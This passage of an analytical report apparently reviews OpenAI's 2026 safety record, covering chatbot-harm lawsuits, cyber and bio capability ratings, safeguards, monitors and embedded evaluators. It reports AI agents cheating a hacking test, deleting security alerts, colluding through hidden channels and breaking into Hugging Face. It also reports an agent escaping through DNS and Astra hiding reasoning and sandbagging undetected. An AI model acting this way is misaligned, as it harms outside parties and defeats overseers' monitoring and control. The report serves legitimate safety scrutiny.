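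OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, which it thought were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Even with an earlier figure, a change would be hard to interpret, because the number depends on how well OpenAI detects threats and how readily it reports them.

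A case OpenAI cited shows why outcomes are hard to judge. Brazilian police arrested a farmer whom they accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies would matter a good deal to his defence and to any assessment of the chatbot, because they would show whether ChatGPT encouraged him or tried to dissuade him.

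OpenAI's referral policy concerns danger to other people, so these figures don't measure how the company responds to suicidal users. The promised report could cover that response, since it is due to include "other community safety issues" and the effectiveness of safeguards, but OpenAI did not list the statistics it would publish. The most useful addition would be an updated estimate of how many users show signs of crisis, with error rates.

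### What research found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that some users had developed a pathological emotional dependence on chatbots or were at risk of it. For the number of such users, it relied on OpenAI's own October 2025 estimate rather than an independent count. It also found emerging evidence that chatbots could worsen existing mental-health problems, for instance by encouraging delusional thinking.

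*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), a paper on measuring whether AI improves people's lives, found that relatively few studies had yet estimated the causal effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one.

A smaller trial had a comparison group, which the 2025 trial by OpenAI and MIT lacked. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. They found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

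This is better evidence about ordinary use than the 2025 trial provided, and it makes a large average effect over three weeks less likely, though a smaller one remains possible. If the two groups were the same size, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, usually considered small to moderate, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The trial was also too small to provide much evidence about rare crises. If 0.07% of participants showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's users, the expected number among 183 people would be about 0.13.

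The researchers also found that people who wanted social connection were more likely to treat the chatbot as human, and that those who did reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This may partly explain how an average effect of zero could hide different experiences. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to want connection, so other differences between them might explain the pattern.

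Evidence of benefit is firmer for chatbots built for treatment. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) cites controlled trials in which two older programs, Woebot and Tess, reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. Both guide users through short exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. ChatGPT answers almost any request and can sustain a conversation for hours, so these results don't automatically apply to it, but they do show that talking to a machine is not harmful in itself.

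The same person can also be both helped by a chatbot and dependent on it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's chats with AI companions, describes a participant who told her chatbot, "You saved me and helped keep me alive". The chatbot had encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. She later told it that she felt guilty for not spending enough time with it. Researchers who asked her only about help or only about dependence could have missed the other.

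Dependence is also hard to measure. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' accounts of their own behaviour did not match some current ideas of AI dependence, particularly those based on time spent. A programmer may use ChatGPT all day without any emotional attachment. This is a reason for caution about the 2025 finding that heavier users ended the month lonelier, and about treating fewer hours of use as proof that a safeguard works.

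### Lawsuits and regulators

The weak evidence on cause matters in court, where families have to connect ChatGPT to a particular death or breakdown. By late February a court had coordinated some of the California cases into a single proceeding under one judge. OpenAI again argued that initial filings often leave out important circumstances. The plaintiffs' lawyers had already told the court they would file more.

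New cases continued through the year. A mother sued over her daughter's death, CBS News reported in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In July a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide, Carroll (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*.

In mid-October Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The boy's father, who is Lebanese, alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to his son's suicide. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits on 1 December.

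Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a very similar suit. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, and in particular misled parents. The states cite its products' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

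Consumer-protection claims of this kind generally depend on whether a company misled the public, so a state may be able to win without proving what caused any one person's death. OpenAI's safety record could then count against it, because the complaints describe its safety measures and promises, including an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, as part of a façade. If courts accept this argument, OpenAI will have a reason to publish evidence that its safeguards work before it advertises them.

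Another open question is when OpenAI has to warn someone. The company asked a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's 200 referrals show that it can recognise some dangerous conversations, though they don't establish that it could have recognised his. Whether OpenAI has a duty to warn could also affect suicide cases, because Trusted Contact and parental alerts give it new ways to warn someone close to the user.

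California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Its definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, and seems broad enough to include ChatGPT. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was also investigating how OpenAI's chatbots might harm children and teenagers.

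## February to September 2026: from the first High cybersecurity rating to the first Critical one

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, but could no longer rule this out. It had given ChatGPT agent a High rating in biology the previous July for much the same reason.

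### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI had looked at past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding serious flaws and turning them into working attacks, running an operation from start to finish, and doing so consistently enough to hit many targets or avoid detection. It matched each skill to a test and set a minimum score. Every earlier model had scored below the minimum on at least one test.

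GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, though most of its improvement was in the "cyber range" of simulated networks. It completed 12 of the 15 scenarios there, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. Its capture-the-flag score did not change. On CVE-Bench, the test based on real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, up from 87%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gain is about three more successful attempts out of 102.

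The model ultimately failed a scenario that required it to avoid setting off security alerts. It set off too many, then got into the system that stored them, deleted them and finished the task. OpenAI had left that system exposed by accident. After the company fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar things without success.

Irregular, the outside testing company, was less impressed. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks, with an average success rate of 86% compared with 68%, but did about the same or slightly worse at finding flaws and evading defences. It completed none of the scenarios in a harder test of long, multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* described the High rating as "a conservative deployment posture". That seems right, because there was little evidence that the model could automate a whole attack on a well-defended target, and OpenAI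 had not claimed otherwise.

### The safeguards that came with the High rating

To guard against misuse, OpenAI largely copied the layered protections it had built for biology. It also started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that required people who often needed the riskier functions to verify their identity. OpenAI could send some other risky requests to a less capable model.

Tests found many weaknesses in these safeguards. On difficult cases, the AI model that judged flagged conversations caught 78% of dangerous requests and 89% of dangerous answers, but about three quarters of the answers it marked as dangerous were harmless. Expert testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked fully. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. That jailbreak worked on 78% of the test requests when testers could try each request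 up to 200 times.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to find and that anyone who used one would still face account monitoring. The Safety Advisory Group agreed that the safeguards were sufficient. As in biology, this argument works best against long campaigns and less well against someone who needs a single working attack and can then carry on without the model.

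In its dispute with the Midas Project over misalignment safeguards, OpenAI argued that the model lacked long-range autonomy. But it conceded in the system card that it had no robust test for that ability. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use would have been inadequate if the framework had required those safeguards, because the monitoring checked activity only after the fact.

The safeguards for a High rating soon became normal. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model to have them, according to OpenAI. All three versions of GPT-5.6, launched in July, were also rated High. OpenAI reported that the two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, could find flaws and produce parts of an attack but could not carry out a whole one on their own.

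### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face happened that same month, during hacking tests of agents running on several of OpenAI's models. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. OpenAI did not intend to release it.

The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and they searched for the answers. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

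OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks the agents could not solve and would not abandon. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

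OpenAI had set these agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and began to divide up the work. Some declined to take part, and one reasoned that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so when a different agent gave it permission.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

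OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. One of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised channel and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system, testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, an OpenAI security alert prompted the investigation that connected the intrusion to the company's models.

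OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that highly capable agents could now get around technical controls, work together without permission and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. It isolated the research model's weights and delayed some training. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the alignment problems separately.

The company also blamed missing safeguards. Its monitors for models' reasoning were not running on these tests, and neither were many of the protections it gives customers. It calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so a different kind of escape would be a better test.

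### From the August notice to the Critical rating

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing a stronger model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from experts' assessments and several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

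OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench because recent models scored too highly on them to be told apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the replacement tests gave a clear result.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
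| Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular, long multi-stage attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last row uses the test on which GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing seven months earlier.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks from known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI distrusted this score because the model might have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 serious, recently published flaws. Astra still did far better than Sol on this version, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

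The best evidence came from attacks on widely used, well-defended software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard tools and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. On an operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in under 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and did not name the products.

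Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with a Critical rating. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI may have got better results from the model by giving it more time or more helpers, as it probably did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened".

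The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described successes against only two in its expert-led tests. I would still accept the rating, because a model that can break into a browser and an operating system within two days, with no hints, can very probably break into others, and waiting for a long list of successes would delay the safeguards.

### The safeguards for Astra

OpenAI had to guard against both misuse and unauthorised action by Astra itself, during development as well as after release.

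During development, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, restricted access to them and required stronger isolation for the systems where the model ran code. Automated monitors checked all of its work with tools, including its written reasoning. In the system OpenAI described in August, a serious alert went to the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and at first only some staff had access.

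Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The rest got past the model, leaving other safeguards to catch them. OpenAI applied stricter refusals to accounts that looked risky, and its monitoring could cover several of a user's conversations at once.

OpenAI also kept Astra's strongest hacking functions from most customers. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gave it a commercial reason to widen access later.

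The evidence about Astra's behaviour is more mixed. In mid-August Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", and Axios took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By September OpenAI was calling Astra its most aligned model so far. Both assessments could be true, because OpenAI had stepped up its alignment training in between.

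In one test based on the July incident, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after these targets in 56% of the runs that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

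Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that a lack of failures in such tests does not prove that the model is reliable elsewhere. Astra can sometimes recognise a test, and a model that recognises one may behave better than it otherwise would.

More seriously, OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade detection, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without OpenAI's monitors noticing, and it could sometimes complete acts of sabotage undetected. OpenAI had not found the model doing this of its own accord. But the company was relying on monitoring as its second line of defence for when alignment failed, and a badly misaligned model is the most likely to hide its reasoning.

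### Did OpenAI follow its own halt rule?

Astra was the first test of the framework's rule that OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped a lot of work in July and August, but it never stopped all work on Astra.

| When | What OpenAI paused | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access; then, for two weeks, some training of models intended for release, including Astra | Work that staff had checked and moved to more secure systems |
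| 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Astra work that did |
| 18 August | Many Astra tasks, and the largest planned training run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 28 August | Some small experimental runs stayed on hold | A large training run restarted |

The paused training was reinforcement learning, the score-based method behind the sycophantic update of April 2025. OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the break-in and the need to secure its systems. The pause therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI obeyed the halt rule, although it went further than the rule required for models that nobody had rated Critical.

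It is unclear exactly when OpenAI specified the safeguards. On 7 August it listed the kinds of controls it was putting in place, such as isolated test environments and encryption. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements since the break-in, with the strictest level for Astra. On 1 September it publicly explained which dangers the safeguards for a Critical model had to cover, and judged Astra's sufficient for release.

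OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, which could have settled the standard in advance. But *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way, and two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra against the 2025 wording.

OpenAI did not discuss the word "halt" in its August and September announcements. It acted as though the rule forbids work without adequate safeguards and allows other work. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which broke the news, attributed this partial pause to the possible Critical rating. OpenAI can point out that the rule applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and that it did not formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September, when the safeguards were largely in place. It can also argue that stopping compliant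 work would have delayed the tests needed to show whether the safeguards were adequate.

On a stricter reading, the rule applied from 7 August. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical as well as those already there. It had also treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out, and the same approach would have made Astra Critical as soon as OpenAI published its notice. On this reading, OpenAI could continue work on Astra only if the list of 7 August already amounted to a Critical standard. Otherwise, it broke the rule for 11 days if it first specified a standard on 18 August, or for 25 days if it did so only on 1 September.

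Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project would date the first Critical model even earlier, to the models behind the Hugging Face break-in. If he was right, OpenAI should have halted their development in July. OpenAI evidently disagreed, since it called Astra the first model it had rated Critical. But the narrow reading of "all severity levels" that Johnston mentioned now looks less convincing, because OpenAI gave Astra that rating without publishing a demonstration for each level.

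I think OpenAI probably kept to the letter of the rule, which requires only that it *specify* safeguards and lets it decide what counts. It also honoured much of the rule's purpose, at a real sacrifice. Axios reported that its rival Anthropic said that month that a pause on its own most capable models would not be required if its safeguards were followed. The hardest part to defend is the restart on 28 August, when OpenAI resumed a large training run for a future version of Astra four days before it told the public that Astra was Critical. Outsiders had no Critical standard to compare its safeguards with.

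### The ratings in biology and self-improvement

Astra's higher rating applied only to cybersecurity. OpenAI's system cards gave these ratings to its main 2026 releases up to September:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | High, as a precaution | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | High | High | Below High |
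| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Critical | High | Below High |

In biology, Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for a High rating. On the fourth, which involved finding errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 45% against a threshold of 54%. These results count refusals as correct answers so that refusing does not make a model appear less capable than it is. This adjustment raised Astra's score on questions about practical laboratory knowledge from 63% to 90%.

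OpenAI still called the High rating precautionary and said further laboratory studies could change it. It also thought that two of the four tests might have become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models.

For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of whether a model can predict the results of biological experiments. All four were based on laboratory data, and three were new. Astra fell short on every one. For instance, it scored at most 0.45 on predicting which coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.75. OpenAI said that such thresholds were difficult to set and that it expected to revise them.

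The older tests had their own defects. In one, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some earlier versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI retired that test.

Astra achieved the highest scores that SecureBio, the outside biosecurity organisation, had recorded on two of its virology tests, but it did no better than Sol on a third test and worse on a fourth. A version of Astra without refusals also produced the first answer to receive full marks on SecureBio's test of evading biosecurity screening, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the method was efficient or reliable enough to work in practice.

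To assess self-improvement, OpenAI tested whether Astra could find the causes of 41 real faults in the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to solve. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), more than Sol but below the indicative threshold for High. Three days after publishing this result, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. The announcement is compatible with the test result because the High threshold is set at the level of a mid-career engineer, not an intern. Even a High rating in self-improvement would not trigger the halt rule.

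## August to December 2026: new rules, and who now does the advertised work

On 18 August 2026, the day after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. No new version was publicly known by early December, but OpenAI had already changed many of its practices, including how it trains models.

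### Two pauses in training

The August pause stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and put the largest planned run on hold. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses "activation classifiers", small programs that check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns at every token (a word or piece of a word). They might therefore catch a model that keeps its intentions out of its written reasoning, as Astra was more inclined to do than Sol. But a classifier will probably miss patterns unlike those it was trained to find.

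Pachocki explained that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. That was a forecasting mistake, and forecasting was one of the Preparedness team's tasks.

The second pause followed a smaller escape, described in the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On 20 September an agent was searching for information as part of a training task. Its environment was supposed to have no internet access, but OpenAI had misconfigured DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The agent used DNS to send questions to an outside chatbot.

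Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. Under OpenAI's August procedure for Astra, staff were expected to pause after a serious alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was false. If the same procedure covered this agent, staff were about two hours late.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and blocked the route in two independent layers. It has since also tried to shorten the delay. Work now stops automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Control Room, which OpenAI introduced on 9 November, can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

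Control Room acts on the computers that run the model, so researchers don't need to write a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, frontier models used in research also stop producing output. The 35-second delay occurs because the system briefly stores each permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

### What a safety case is

Eight days into the September pause, OpenAI published its early guidelines for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

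If OpenAI claimed that a model can't reach the internet during training, it could support the claim by showing that the training computers have no outside connection, and that a team of its strongest models spent a month trying to get out and failed. Some doubt would remain, because the attacking models might have missed a route such as DNS, or the new model might become better at hacking than them before its training ended.

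OpenAI could reduce the second doubt by repeating the attack with newer models as training went on. It could also make the more modest claim that an escaped model would be noticed and stopped before it did serious damage. That would require different evidence, such as how quickly monitors had caught deliberate escapes in practice runs. Someone would then have to decide whether the remaining doubt was small enough to justify continuing, and reconsider if engineers changed the network.

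The Safeguards Report in the 2025 framework already served a similar purpose before release. The main change is the timing, since the July and September escapes both happened long before any release.

Claims about what a model is inclined to do are harder to support. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them:

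1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while staff were using it.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a year without a detected attempt proves little. OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest the fourth is the weak point, because the model could sometimes commit sabotage undetected when instructed to.

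OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complications. It has some safety case documentation, since it has agreed to show it to outside assessors. In September it was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into settled practice.

### From research to release

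OpenAI gave its fullest account of its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The safeguards depend on what stage a model has reached, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and experiments in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
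| Internal use | Employees' ordinary work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

日本時事新聞 reports that in the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It puts three barriers around a model: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the physical computer, and a boundary that cuts off the whole group of computers from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers.

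Research can be riskier than ordinary use for reasons besides unfinished safety training. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. A typical customer would use far fewer. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

OpenAI regards the move to internal use as a large change in risk. Models used by employees can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before allowing internal use, OpenAI tests whether a model tries to get round restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. Staff who use Codex, the programming tool, must normally let the Auto-Review system check risky actions and send them back for approval. Monitors look especially for models that send confidential data outside the company.

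After release, OpenAI can no longer examine everyone's work as closely, and some users will try to cause harm. It investigates suspicious activity across several accounts, which can reveal a plan that no single conversation would. It reserves some of its models' strongest abilities for vetted users, through Daybreak for security specialists and Rosalind for the life sciences. OpenAI also arranges outside tests of its most capable models before release.

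When a safeguard fails, OpenAI is supposed to investigate even if nobody was harmed, and to disclose the failure where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group makes the decision, a power it does not have over releases.

### How this compares with the 2025 text

The 2025 framework still appears to be in force. OpenAI rated Astra under it on 1 September, and none of OpenAI's nine most recent safety posts as of 9 November included a replacement. By December the published text was almost 20 months old. OpenAI may still have kept its promise of a yearly review, because a review doesn't have to end in a new version.

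A comparison with what OpenAI now does gives some idea of what the rewrite may have to cover.

| Question | Framework of April 2025 | Practice described in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What mainly determines the safeguards? | The model's rating in each Tracked Category | The stage the model has reached |
| When does OpenAI review a model? | Before public release, and before some internal use of much more capable agents | Before each move to the next stage |
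| How does it protect training? | Security controls from High; full safeguards during development at Critical | Isolation from the internet and monitoring for all frontier models |

The new arrangement is much better suited to the Hugging Face incident, because rules that mainly covered releases gave little protection against a model OpenAI never planned to release.

However, the November account can't fully replace the framework, because a description of current practice is easier to change than a policy and doesn't settle the old argument about what safeguards a Critical rating requires before development can continue. OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal obligations, the Frontier Governance Framework. On publishing it in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI explains that the two documents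 may define catastrophic risk differently, so a change to one need not change the other.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that competing developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that each be required to show its safeguards are adequate before passing a limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help decide when a check is due.

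The proposal addresses the same problem as the framework's clause on marginal risk, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Common limits would remove much of the reason to use that clause. But OpenAI did not specify the first limit or the evidence needed to pass the monitoring check. Developers could use a perplexity score to determine when the check was due, but not whether a model had passed it.

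### The embedded assessors

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can also examine training and monitoring. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators.

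| Assessor | Subject | Access or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help find faults and problems with alignment during training | Specialists working with OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a later study of monitors planned | Saved versions of the model, records of its work and monitoring results |
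| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |

METR's terms let it set its own priorities within the training run, which makes it harder for OpenAI to steer METR towards well-behaved examples. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work but welcomed the extra help.

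Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions in the most detail. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff and provides their computing resources. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

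Both Transluce and Apollo can publish reports, subject to redactions. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo must establish it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can publicly report the refusal.

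A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. If it discovered another internal model behaving like the one that broke into Hugging Face, its published report would omit the finding, but Transluce will give the complete version to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

On 12 September Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks the November agreements fall short of that promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz was still pleased with the choice of assessors and hoped the pilot would lead to something stronger. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

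*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. These should cover alignment, the monitoring of agents used inside the company, and those agents' security controls and permissions. OpenAI's temporary pilot includes the first two, but none of the four assessments focuses on the third. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

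### Paul Christiano and the board committee

The committee that will receive Transluce's full report gained a prominent critic of the industry on 9 September, when Paul Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit board. Christiano, an alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

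Christiano was worried that AI systems could soon do all the work of AI research, so each improvement would speed up the next. If this happened while developers were still training agents to get as much reward as possible, the agents might seek power and hide their actions from people. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three. These are subjective estimates, but they imply that he expects the annual risk to grow, since a constant 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years.

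Christiano did not intend his appointment as an endorsement of OpenAI, and he asked outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. He brings technical knowledge to a committee that can delay releases but depends on others for its evidence. As one member, he can't delay a release alone, and outsiders will rarely know what the committee has seen.

### Robinson's resignation and the dismissals

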